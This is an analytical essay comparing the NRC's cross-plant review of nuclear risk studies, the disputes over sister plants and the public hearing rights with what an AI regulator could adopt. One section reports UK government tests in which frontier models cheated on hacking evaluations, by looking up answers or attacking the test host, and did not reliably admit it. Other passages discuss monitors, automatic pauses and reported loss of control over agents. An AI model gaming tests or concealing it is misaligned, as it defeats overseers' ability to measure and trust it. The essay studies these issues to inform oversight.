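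The regulator would also have to draw reviewers from a small pool. Many of those who understand frontier models well enough to review a study have worked for a developer, hope to, or own shares in one. The regulator could bar reviewers from judging a recent employer and require them to disclose their investments. It could also assign two evaluators to each full study and have them write down their main concerns before comparing notes. Large differences between their concerns would help the regulator judge how far to trust either evaluator.

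## Comparing studies across the industry

The NRC's staff could judge from a single study whether an owner had searched its plant properly, but they had to compare studies to learn how common a weakness was or why the owners of similar plants had reported very different risks. In May 1993, before all the studies had arrived, the Commission asked for an account of the programme's main achievements. It also wanted any conclusions the staff could draw about how the industry's risk compared with the NRC's safety goals (Taylor, 1994, *Status of IPE and IPEEE Insights Programs*). The staff gave their main answer in the Perspectives report, NUREG-1560.

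### Lining up 75 studies

The NRC lists four steps in the November 1996 draft:

1. Collect each plant's core damage frequency, and sort its accident sequences into standard classes.
2. Compare plants of the same type, noting the range, the average and any outliers.
3. Look for the causes of the differences in the plants' designs, in how owners ran them, and in the analysts' assumptions.
4. Decide which findings apply to a whole type of plant and which to only one plant.

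In the first and probably most tedious step, the reviewers defined nine classes of accident, such as station blackout, internal flooding and loss of coolant through a broken pipe. When an owner had used other classes, the reviewers re-sorted its accident sequences, often by going back to the individual strings of failures behind them.

The NRC staff also needed common names for equipment, because owners had different names for the same thing. According to the NRC's 1997 user's guide, *Individual Plant Examination Database*, the staff drew up one list of systems for all reactors. For each system at each plant, they recorded its local name, how many duplicates it had, what it depended on, and whether it failed in the main accident sequences. Anyone could then look up, for example, which plants would lose their emergency water supply if a particular cooling system failed. The staff had not verified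 the owners' data, and they warned that comparisons could mislead unless users allowed for differences between analysts.

For the second step, the staff sorted reactors by type. They divided boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the reactor itself, into three groups by age. They divided pressurized-water reactors, which make steam in separate generators, into five groups by manufacturer and, for Westinghouse plants, by number of cooling loops. They grouped the containment buildings separately, into five types.

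| Group | Core damage frequencies that owners reported |
| --- | --- |
| Boiling-water, oldest | 4 to 50 per million reactor-years, average 20 |
| Boiling-water, middle | The widest spread of the three, with one two-reactor plant far below the rest |
| Boiling-water, newest | A much narrower spread |
| Babcock & Wilcox | Less than a fivefold spread, average 30 per million |
| Combustion Engineering | One two-reactor plant well above the rest |
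| Westinghouse, two loops | A considerable spread |
| Westinghouse, three loops | Generally the highest of the pressurized-water groups |
| Westinghouse, four loops | The widest spread of the five, with one two-reactor plant far below the rest |

The averages need some care because the staff counted every reactor, so a site with three reactors counted three times even if its owner had submitted one study. Three of the Babcock & Wilcox group's seven reactors were at Oconee in South Carolina, so one team's assumptions had three-sevenths of the weight in that group's average. Most owners also reported a single best estimate, while a few reported the mean of a range, and the staff plotted both together.

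Accident estimates varied greatly across the industry. At the high end, the first estimate for Watts Bar in Tennessee was one accident in 3,030 reactor-years, or 330 per million, according to Lochbaum (2000), *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critical report for the Union of Concerned Scientists. That is about 80 times the lowest estimate for the oldest group of boiling-water reactors, and the owner of Susquehanna in Pennsylvania reported a considerably lower figure still.

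### Similar reactors, different risks

Reactors from the same manufacturer had similar risks to some extent. Owners of boiling-water reactors reported lower risk figures on average, largely because these reactors have more ways of adding water and can more easily lower their pressure to let it in. But many boiling-water reactors had higher figures than many pressurized-water ones.

Grouping by design helped even less for pressurized-water reactors. Camp, Dingman and colleagues, contractors and NRC staff who worked on the comparison, report in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* that core damage frequencies generally varied more within the groups than between them. The Westinghouse three-loop plants had the highest figures and the Babcock & Wilcox plants the lowest, but the gap between the two averages was only about as large as the spread within either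 group.

Even among the six reactors in the oldest boiling-water group, the main class of accident varied. Five studies covered these reactors, and in each study one class dominated. Loss of coolant made up about 80 per cent of the total at Big Rock Point in Michigan, while failure to remove heat from the containment made up about 75 per cent at the two Dresden reactors. Station blackout dominated at the other three reactors.

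Camp and colleagues attributed much of the variation to support systems, which supply electricity, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air to other equipment. Reactors of the same model were nearly identical, but the rest of the plant could differ greatly. A support system failure can disable several safety systems, so the less standardized parts of a plant often had the most influence on the result.

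Big Rock Point, for instance, could keep its turbine running to power itself after losing its connection to the grid, so blackouts hardly mattered there. Millstone 1 in Connecticut had one diesel generator and one gas turbine, which were unlikely to fail from a shared cause. But the turbine was less reliable than a diesel, and both were often out for maintenance. These problems were an important reason for the plant's relatively high blackout figure. A backup of a different design, like the one in the earlier blackout example, is less useful if it is often unavailable.

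### Differences between analysts

Some of the spread came from analysts' choices, such as which equipment to count on. In the newest group of boiling-water reactors, only two owners assumed that small pumps in the control rod system could add enough water soon after the main pumps failed. Other owners may have had much the same pumps but did not count on them in this way.

The NRC had left the definition of core damage open, which also affected the results. Kukielka and Jebsen, two engineers who wrote in a personal capacity but were clearly familiar with the Susquehanna study, give an example in *Comments on NUREG-1560, Vol. 1, Draft* (1997). At Susquehanna, they wrote, two of those small pumps could prevent damage even though the water would stay below the top of the fuel for about two hours. The strictest definition would still have counted this as an accident.

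The choice of computer program could matter even more. Susquehanna's owner first used an industry program to estimate how often a damaged core would go on to melt through the reactor vessel, one of the main results for the second half of the accident, and got 30 per cent. It then switched to a program developed for the NRC and got 1 per cent for the same, unchanged plant. With the second program, operators had roughly four hours to restore the water supply, rather than about one.

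Input data also caused differences. For example, owners chose how many years of their own records to use, and those with few recorded grid failures could assume that blackouts would be rare.

Estimates of human error were especially hard to compare. In some accidents at a boiling-water reactor, operators have to lower the pressure by hand before the low-pressure pumps can add water. About 80 per cent of the 27 studies of such plants found this action important, yet even the mid-range estimates of operator error differed by a factor of 30 to 100. Camp and colleagues found reasonable explanations for many of the differences. One low figure, from the Cooper plant in Nebraska, was for a slow accident in which operators would have up to four hours to act. The lowest figure, Susquehanna's, was a direct result of that study's method.

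They also warned that owners could agree and still be wrong. If two owners assume that their control rooms and training are average, they will get similar error rates without either having checked. Comparing studies is a good way to expose unusual assumptions, but it can make a shared assumption look like a finding.

### The Susquehanna outlier

Susquehanna's very low total raised the question of how the NRC should treat an outlier. In the draft, the staff attributed the total to optimistic assumptions about equipment, operators and common-cause failures. Kukielka and Jebsen replied that the owner had used an alternative method that the NRC had accepted in advance, and that the result was not directly comparable with that of a conventional PRA.

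Kukielka and Jebsen also argued that pessimistic assumptions about common-cause failure discouraged real improvements. Their example was the plant's four diesel generators. Originally, certain pairs of failures were enough to cause a blackout, but after the owner changed the cooling arrangements, all four generators had to fail. An analyst who used typical industry figures for common-cause failure would have assumed that one cause could easily stop all four anyway, and would have concluded that the change wasn't worth its cost.

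They had a point, because a pessimistic assumption isn't always a safe one. But one plant's records are weak grounds for ruling out a rare failure, and a study that omits such failures will make its plant look safer than others whether or not it is. The NRC could have dealt with both problems by asking every owner for two totals, one using the owner's assumptions and one using a standard set. The gap between them would have shown how much a low total depended on the analysts' assumptions.

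Kukielka and Jebsen agreed with many of the programme's critics that the "bottom line" numbers were perhaps the least useful result of a PRA, and that its strength was the systematic search.

### The argument over sister plants

In August 2000, David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, used the studies to attack the NRC's growing reliance on PRA. He picked pairs of plants that should have had nearly the same risk.

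Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built from the same Westinghouse blueprints. In Callaway's study, the most likely route to core damage began with a flood in Room 3101, which was full of electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has a Room 3101 with similar equipment, but in its owner's study, core damage from a flood there was 10 times less likely. A small coolant leak ranked fifth among the dangers at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek, where it was 20 times less likely to damage the core.

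Indian Point 2 and 3 stand side by side on the Hudson River, but they had different owners at the time of the studies. The estimated core damage frequency was 27 per cent higher at Indian Point 3. For one type of accident, a leak into connected piping, the estimates differed by 89 per cent. The owner of Indian Point 3 said a detailed comparison was difficult because the two teams had divided the analysis differently between event trees and fault trees.

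The Tennessee Valley Authority owned the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants and prepared both of their risk studies. It estimated one accident in 26,525 years at Sequoyah and one in 3,030 years at Watts Bar, the newer plant. It later recalculated the Watts Bar figure as one in 12,500 years.

Lochbaum gives the first Watts Bar ratio as "about 13 times" in his summary and "nearly 10 times" in the main text. His own figures give

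26,525 / 3,030 = 8.8 before the recalculation, and

26,525 / 12,500 = 2.1 after it.

Lochbaum therefore overstated the original gap, though a factor of nearly nine between sister plants still needs an explanation. The recalculation alone changed the Watts Bar figure by a factor of 4.1, about twice the gap that remained. Lochbaum believed that the company had adjusted its assumptions until the plant met the NRC's goal. The company could also have counted real improvements or corrected mistakes, and the totals alone don't show which explanation is right. He took the Sequoyah figure from a document dated 1998 and the Watts Bar figures from one dated 1994, so he may not have been comparing studies of the same age.

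The three pairs differ in strength as evidence. The two teams' results at Indian Point differed by 27 per cent, which is close agreement by the standards of PRA. Wolf Creek and Callaway are the most damaging pair, because their rankings of the most important dangers differed and owners used those rankings to choose repairs. Lochbaum concluded that a study was no meaningful guide even to the relative risks within a single plant.

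The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards answered that October, saying that sister plants are often less alike than they look. St. Lucie 1 and 2 in Florida have different fuel assemblies, and Unit 2 has many more control rods. Other pairs had different engineering firms, support systems, procedures or control rooms, and all of these differences should affect a PRA. The committee accepted that the analysts and their approach also affect the results. It conceded that some PRAs were deficient, but thought it very unlikely that anyone would use those in regulatory decisions, because the staff examined a PRA more closely when more depended on it.

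This was a fair general reply, and it fits the finding about support systems. But St. Lucie was not one of Lochbaum's examples, and the committee did not explain why a flood in Room 3101 was ten times more dangerous in Missouri than in Kansas. The doors or drains may have been different, or one team may have assumed that somebody would notice the water.

I think both sides undervalued the disagreement between the two studies. An engineer at Wolf Creek who read Callaway's study would have had a strong reason to inspect Room 3101. Both studies could be right if the rooms differed, but if the rooms were the same, one study was wrong and the engineer would have a good idea where the error was.

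To separate differences between plants from differences between analysts, each team has to study both plants. Suppose two teams estimate the annual chance of the same accident at plants A and B, and get these invented results:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team 1 | 2 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Team 2 | 6 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 |

Both teams find plant B twice as dangerous as plant A, but Team 2's figures are three times as high as Team 1's for both plants. If each team had studied only one plant, as usually happened in the NRC's programme, with Team 1 on plant A and Team 2 on plant B, plant B would have looked six times as dangerous as plant A.

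### A standard for PRAs

Lochbaum and the committee agreed that PRAs needed quality standards. Engineering societies were already writing them, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 2002. The NRC endorsed it, with qualifications, two years later.

The standard set a common definition of core damage and requirements for each part of a PRA, but let analysts choose their methods. It had three levels of detail, so an owner could match the quality of the analysis to the decision it supported. Independent engineers had to review the PRA against the requirements. NRC staff could then spend less time checking the basic model and more on the assumptions behind a particular request.

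The committee expected a standard to make results depend less on who did the analysis. A standard could do this by requiring teams to justify their choices and consider the same kinds of failure. But two competent teams could follow every requirement and still disagree about how often a tired operator would miss an alarm.

The standard came 14 years after the NRC asked for the first studies, by which time there were many PRAs, flawed in different ways, to learn from. Kukielka and Jebsen had predicted in 1997 that quality would come from repeated use and peer review rather than from a definition written in advance. An AI regulator would need common definitions and scenarios from the start so that it could compare studies, but detailed rules for estimating probabilities could wait until it had seen a round or two of bad estimates.

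### What to group when there are no reactor types

An AI regulator would have perhaps half a dozen large developers to compare, whereas the NRC had 108 reactors. The regulator couldn't learn much from an average of six, and one odd result would shift that average considerably. It also couldn't easily sort the models by design. Frontier language models share features such as the basic transformer architecture, early training on large amounts of text, and later training by reinforcement learning. But developers generally keep the important details secret, such as a model's size, its training data and the exact training rewards.

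AI developers' secrecy may be a smaller obstacle to comparing their studies than it seems. The NRC knew who had built each pressurized-water reactor, but found that the builder explained less of the difference in results between plants than the pumps, cables and ventilation around the reactor. Something similar may be true of AI developers, at least for incidents like theft. Two companies with nearly identical models could face different risks of theft if one let 2,000 employees copy the weights and the other let 20.

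A regulator could group its comparisons in other ways:

| Group by | What the regulator could learn | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Whether models with similar training fail in similar ways | Developers keep designs secret, and similar models may have very different protection |
| Scenario | How well each developer would cope with the same event | Analysts may read the same description differently |
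| Access | Whether the danger comes mainly from the public, business customers, staff or AI agents | One model usually has all four kinds of user |
| Safeguard | Whether filters or monitors of the same kind share a weakness | Companies use the same name for different things |

Scenarios are probably the best place to start comparing studies, because every developer can answer the same question without revealing how it trains its models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) already tests frontier models this way, one risk at a time. It examines scenarios in which a model escapes to assess self-replication, and how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools to assess uncontrolled AI research.

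Once the regulator has results for each scenario, it can group them by safeguard to look for causes. If three developers do badly when their monitoring system fails, and all three have alarms that depend on the same signal as the automatic pause, that shared dependence is a likely explanation, and other companies can check their own systems for it. Grouping results by model design would still help with weaknesses in the models, because a trick that gets past one model's training may well work on another with similar training. The regulator could confidentially ask developers for enough detail to look for such patterns.

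### Comparisons of AI models so far

Nobody has compared full risk studies from different developers, because developers don't yet produce studies that follow a common plan. But researchers have compared how some of the developers' models behave.

Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task or breaks the rules, such as by looking up the solution online or attacking the computer that runs the test. Another AI model read the records of each run and flagged attempts to cheat.

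Every model AISI tested cheated at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for four of them, over 475 runs each: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter a lot.

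These figures support only a rough ranking. GPT-5.4 cheated in about 67 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 43. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is about 13 runs, which could easily be chance. Repeated runs of the same task are less informative than runs of different tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The monitor model that flags cheating could also distort the ranking. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor can miss attempts. Suppose two models both cheat in 15 per cent of runs, but the monitor misses 10 per cent of the first model's attempts and 40 per cent of the second's. Their measured rates would be 13.5 and 9 per cent, so the second would wrongly appear to cheat less. Asking the models whether they cheated doesn't solve this, because they did not reliably admit it and described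 it as wrong less than half the time.

These four rates come from only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator that tested more companies would also need to check whether knowing a model's developer helps predict its behavior.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one company's two models cheat in 2 and 50 per cent of runs, and another company's two models in 6 and 40 per cent. Models from the same company differ by at least 34 percentage points, while the two companies' best models differ by only 4. The manufacturer's name would then be a poor guide to risk, as it was with pressurized-water reactors. The regulator would have to compare individual models, and probably specific versions and their safeguards, because a company's customer could get either of its models.

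The British tests don't cover how well a company protects its models from theft or how quickly its staff can stop an agent, so the cheating rates fall well short of showing which company is safer. A cheating rate also counts looking up an answer the same as attacking someone else's computer. A regulator should separate the kinds of cheating, as AISI does.

Non-profit groups, including SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have instead graded companies on their safety policies and practices. These grades can show whether a company has published a threshold, named somebody who can stop a release, or promised an outside review. Ranking companies on these public commitments is useful because the law leaves so much of the content to them, but the grades can't reliably show whether the safeguards work. For example, METR's review suggests that a grader with only the public evidence would have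 rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly.

A regulator could still use both the tests and the grades. It could use bad test results to decide which models to ask about, and gaps in a policy to decide which documents to request. But it would need to see the safeguards and the tests together to rank developers by how well they had controlled the risk.

### A first AI perspectives report

The final Perspectives report mainly covered the improvements owners made, the features and assumptions that drove the results, and the strengths and weaknesses of the methods. An AI regulator could use the same outline. It would make sense to begin with the improvements, because they are the findings most likely to help other companies.

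The NRC found that many repairs would work at more than one plant, and some would work at both main types of reactor. For example, procedures and portable fans for cooling a room after its ventilation failed were useful at both boiling-water and pressurized-water plants. AI developers could also share repairs, even if their models differ. If one company finds that an employee kept access for a week after leaving, every other company can check its own accounts the same afternoon.

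The main part of the report could then cover one starting event at a time. The page for a monitoring system that fails while AI agents keep working might look like this. The developers and figures are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring failures last year | 4 | 4 | Not recorded |
| Automatic pause | Has its own signal | Shares the alarm's signal | None |
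| Independent safeguards remaining | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated frequency of an unstopped agent | Once in 25,000 years | Once in 1,250 years | Once in 50,000 years |
| Basis for the estimate | Logs, drills and tests | Logs, drills and tests | Staff judgment |

Developer C appears to have the weakest protection and to know the least about it, even though it looks best on estimated frequency alone. The regulator should therefore always publish the frequency with the other rows of the table, and should not average the three developers' frequencies.

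After the scenario pages, the report would need a section on methods, with four kinds of check:

- **Definitions.** Reviewers would look for companies that had counted the same event differently, and sort the results again where they could, as the NRC did with accident classes.
- **Standard assumptions.** Each developer would recalculate its main results with a common set of inputs, so that readers could see how much an unusually low estimate depended on its own choices.
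- **Swapped teams.** For one or two scenarios a year, the same outside team would study two developers, and a second team would repeat the work.
- **Shared assumptions.** Reviewers would list anything that every developer had taken for granted, and ask what evidence any of them had.

The NRC asked, among other things, whether every owner with a certain type of containment had assumed that its hydrogen igniters, which burn off the gas before it can build up, were highly reliable. All five studies of such plants concluded that the igniters' existing power supply was adequate. The owners may well have been right, but five studies that share an assumption provide less reassurance than five independent tests. AI developers hire from the same small group of researchers and often use the same outside testers, so they could easily share a blind spot.

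The regulator would have to decide whether to name the companies. The NRC named the plants, and with only six developers, most readers would probably guess which company was which anyway. The regulator could withhold the details of a weakness until the company had repaired it, then publish the company's name and the repair together.

It would also need to work much faster than the NRC, which took nine years from its first letter to the final comparison. A small team might manage a short report within six months if it set the definitions in advance and developers submitted their annual studies on the same date. Some models in the report would already be out of date, but a company that learned from it that its alarm and automatic pause relied on the same signal could still fix them.

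## Public access and the right to contest

Suppose a resident of Missouri wants to know why a flood in Callaway's Room 3101 looks ten times more dangerous than one in the same room at Wolf Creek. If Callaway's study is public, she can read the estimate. If it is also on a docket, the public file of a regulatory proceeding, she can read the NRC's questions and the owner's answers. If she has a right to contest the study, the owner has to answer her questions too, and an independent board rules on the dispute. The plant examinations and much of the NRC's correspondence about them were public, but submitting an examination gave nobody a right to contest it.

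### What outsiders could read

Owners submitted most of their studies in the early 1990s, and Lochbaum found them "readily available" in the NRC's Public Document Room in 2000. A visitor could read about the reported accident sequences, the main assumptions and the planned repairs. The owners kept the rest of the analysis in their files and did not have to publish it.

Few plant owners sent the NRC later revisions of their risk studies. So when Lochbaum criticized PRA, he used the old studies, and the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected that they were "substantially out of date". But it acknowledged that he had no alternative, because the newer studies were not public. The committee warned that people might lose confidence in decisions based on analyses they couldn't see, and said the situation should be rectified.

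The committee asked for access to the PRAs that the NRC used in its decisions. An owner that used a PRA only to plan its own maintenance could presumably have kept it private.

Less than a year later, the attacks of September 2001 led the NRC to restrict access further. It took its website offline that October and removed documents that might help an attacker before restoring the site. It has since withheld detailed risk information that it considers sensitive. The security risk is real, because a list of the failures that would together damage a core is useful to saboteurs as well as repair crews.

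Someone who wants to take part in a licensing case may still see some of this material. The NRC has procedures for giving potential parties access to certain sensitive unclassified information, generally if they show that they need it and promise not to disclose it. Under Section 2.390 of its regulations, which covers commercial secrets, the NRC must balance companies' competitive positions against the public's right to know the basis for its decisions. The NRC revised that section in late 2025 without asking for public comment, although, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), the change appeared to affect the public interest to some degree.

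### How an outsider becomes a party

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act gives outsiders a right to a hearing when the NRC is deciding whether to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a licence. Anyone whose interest the decision may affect can ask for one. Intervention, as lawyers call it, goes roughly like this:

1. The NRC announces that it is considering a decision. Petitioners have traditionally had 60 days to respond.
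2. The petitioner shows standing, meaning that the decision could harm them and that a ruling in their favour could prevent the harm. In cases about building or running a reactor, licensing boards have generally presumed that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing.
3. The petitioner proposes at least one contention, a specific and supported objection.
4. A licensing board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit the petitioner and which contentions to hear.
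5. The parties exchange documents and present evidence, and the board decides. The loser can appeal to the Commission and then to a federal court.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Section 2.309 of the NRC's regulations, *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions*, contains the tests. A contention must raise a specific issue, explain the basis for it, fall within the scope of the proceeding, and matter to a finding the NRC must make. The petitioner must also offer supporting facts or expert opinion and identify the part of the application that is wrong or missing.

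The bare objection "the plant's risk estimate is too low" would fail. The station blackout example can illustrate one that might pass. Suppose the owner asks to test the two diesel generators less often, and concedes that their failure rate would rise from 3 to 4 per cent. If the generators fail independently, the chance of core damage from a blackout rises from 9 to 16 in a million per year, an increase of 7. But if 5 per cent of failures also disable the other generator, the chance rises from 24 to 36 in a million, an increase of 12.

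Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, its guidance on such requests, the NRC would not normally consider a change that raises core damage frequency by more than 10 in a million. A neighbour could therefore argue that the owner had ignored shared causes, cite the page where it did so, attach an engineer's statement about a bad batch of fuel, and show that the omission could change the decision. This is much more specific than a general complaint about nuclear power, so a board would have good reason to hear it.

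But the neighbour would need to find the page. If the owner submitted only a summary and kept the fault trees private, she might suspect the mistake but be unable to identify it. Meeting the tests for a contention requires a level of access that the public often doesn't have.

### Why nobody could contest an examination directly

An owner's reply to the 1988 letter gave the NRC information that might later lead it to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a license, but the reply itself did none of these things. Under the terms of section 189a, therefore, neither the reply nor the staff's finding that a study had met the letter's intent triggered a hearing.

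An order to make a repair would have helped a neighbour only a little. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to give a hearing to the Massachusetts attorney general, who wanted stricter measures at the Pilgrim plant than the agency had ordered. The court held that the NRC could limit the hearing to whether its own order was justified. A neighbour who thought an ordered repair too weak would probably have been refused a hearing too.

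An outsider could wait for a licensing decision that depended on the same analysis, and this sometimes worked. Most owners who applied to renew their licences had to study further ways of reducing the harm from a severe accident, and they used their PRAs to do it. Boards admitted several contentions about those studies.

The other route was a petition under section 2.206, which lets anyone ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The petitioner doesn't need standing or a pending decision. But the NRC's staff decide whether to act, the petitioner has no right to a hearing, and courts rarely review a refusal.

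### Indian Point

One of these petitions led to the best example of a plant risk study argued before a board. In September 1979, six months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the NRC to shut down the two working reactors at Indian Point, roughly 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan. The NRC staff refused but ordered some extra safety measures. The Commission then voluntarily set up a special proceeding, and in 1981 it gave a licensing board seven questions. The board would hear evidence and make recommendations, and the Commission would decide.

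The questions covered the risk of a serious accident, how that risk compared with the risk from other plants, the effect of the extra measures, emergency planning, and the consequences of shutting the reactors down. The NRC's staff took part, as did the reactors' owners, Consolidated Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the New York Public Interest Research Group appeared together. Other participants included Friends of the Earth, the Audubon Society, a local parents' group and nearby counties.

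The owners brought a full Level III PRA that included earthquakes, wind and fire. Congress's auditors summarized it in GAO's *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983). The owners' analysts estimated the annual chance of a core melting at one in 2,100 for Unit 2, mostly from external hazards, and one in 5,300 for Unit 3, mostly from failures inside the plant. People living nearby faced the risk from both reactors, which adds up to about one melted core every 1,500 years.

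The analysts were much more reassuring about deaths. They estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that an accident would cause an early death once in 1.7 million years, and 100 or more later cancer deaths once in 1,400 years.

Reviewers found significant errors and omissions, and thought the results were more uncertain than the analysts had estimated. They could not say whether the true risk was higher or lower. GAO concluded that the study had identified the main contributors to risk but not the precise level, and that comparing Indian Point with other plants would be extremely difficult. This was unfortunate because the Commission had asked about that comparison. Few other plants had a PRA, and those that did had used different methods.

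The board sent its recommendations to the Commission in October 1983. In May 1985 the Commission decided that neither a shutdown nor further safety measures were warranted. The reactors kept running during the more than five and a half years that the Union of Concerned Scientists waited for an answer to its petition.

The proceeding still put the owners' analysis in front of people who wanted to find mistakes in it. Although it was meant to bring out the facts, it also gave the owners a reason to withhold some from another arm of government. According to the same report, GAO wanted to compare the reviewers' criticisms with the analysts' rebuttals, but the owners were reluctant to hand over the rebuttals while the hearings were under way.

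### Faster hearings

The NRC has since rewritten its hearing rules several times, most recently in a rule announced on 30 October 2026 (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Hearings often took years, but the new rule creates three tracks based on the application's complexity and aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. It was due to take effect in early December and applies only to hearing opportunities that open after that.

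The NRC made the change mainly because of a presidential order of May 2025, which gives it 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one can keep running. According to the NRC's March proposal for the rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the old hearing schedules would usually have exceeded those limits, and boards sometimes missed even the old schedules by a wide margin. Boards generally waited for the staff to finish their review before hearing evidence. They will now start hearing it as soon as practicable after admitting a contention.

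Under the March proposal, petitioners would also put more of their evidence in their first filing, and parties would have to exchange fewer documents. The proposal would allow a second round of contentions when new information appeared, but after a set date, a new contention would have to meet the stricter standard for reopening a case. The agency projected that the changes would save the public, the industry and the government a combined $51.7 million over five years.

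The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the proposal did not materially change the tests for standing or for contentions, though it cut the time for meeting them. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) called the plan a meaningful improvement whose success would depend on how the NRC carried it out. That is probably right for a company with lawyers on hand, but a residents' group may now have to find and pay an engineer before the NRC staff publish the review that would have helped the engineer decide what to examine.

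The NRC has also changed when it holds mandatory hearings, which the law requires for new reactors even if nobody objects. Exchange Monitor (2026) reports that the Commission used to hold them after the staff's review, to check whether the review was adequate. Under a policy announced in June, it will hold them early, when public input can be most useful.

### No decision to intervene in

Most of this depends on a licence. A frontier AI developer generally doesn't need one to train or sell a model, so there is no pending decision for a neighbour, a hospital or a rival to challenge, and a law copied from section 189a would have nothing to apply to. California and New York require documents from developers, but neither state approves the model.

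Deciding who has standing to object would also be difficult for AI. The fifty-mile test is crude, but it separates people near a reactor from people far away. A stolen model could help someone attack a hospital anywhere, so a similar test for AI would admit either nearly everybody or nobody. The regulator would have to screen objections mostly by their quality.

A hearing could also outlast the model it was about. A board might spend months deciding whether a model was tested adequately, and the company might then withdraw the model a week after the ruling. Rulings about how quickly staff notice a failed alarm, or how many employees can copy a model, would stay useful for longer.

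Some of the evidence would also be dangerous to disclose or valuable to competitors. A contention about theft might depend on the route a thief would take through the company's network, and one about dangerous requests might depend on a phrase that gets past the filter. A competitor could intervene mainly to learn how a model works. The NRC's non-disclosure procedures help protect information about a fixed building when only a few experts see it. They might offer less protection when an expert who has signed a non-disclosure agreement joins another AI company the following year.

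### What AI law offers instead

California's SB 53 relies on publication, but lets developers decide what to redact. A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, as in New York. By contrast, a nuclear plant owner that wants to keep a document confidential has to justify this to the NRC, which makes the decision.

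There is also not much of a public docket. Developers publish their frameworks and model reports on their own websites, but the incident reports and assessments of internal risk that they send to the state are exempt from California's public records law. An outsider can usually read what a company chose to publish, but not what the state asked about it or how the company replied.

SB 53 gives some employees a way to tell the authorities what outsiders can't see. It protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

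Employees with these protections could disclose some of what a party would learn at a hearing, because an engineer may already know that the alarm and the automatic pause share a signal. But an engineer who maintains the alarm and has no formal responsibility for safety might not qualify for protection. An employee also has to notice the problem and be willing to report a colleague's work, whereas a party to a hearing can ask for the wiring diagram.

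Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. That helps if an incident has already happened, but a reader who finds a bad assumption in a published framework has no right to a reply.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under that act.

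The EU offers slightly more. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can send the AI Office a reasoned complaint that the model's developer has broken the rules. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. Neither group can demand a hearing, but the panel in particular is fairly close to being an outsider the regulator has to take seriously.

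### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The nuisance claim treats careless AI testing a little like a factory polluting a river.

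Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is right, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. Bonta's office had the power to demand the number, and it served a subpoena on 30 September and filed the suit less than seven weeks later.

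Bonta alleges that even after his office issued a subpoena, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. He says the company's response consisted of a small amount of public material, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

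Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count differently, perhaps by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement, and reach a far larger sum. The order to change its practices is probably the more important remedy either way.

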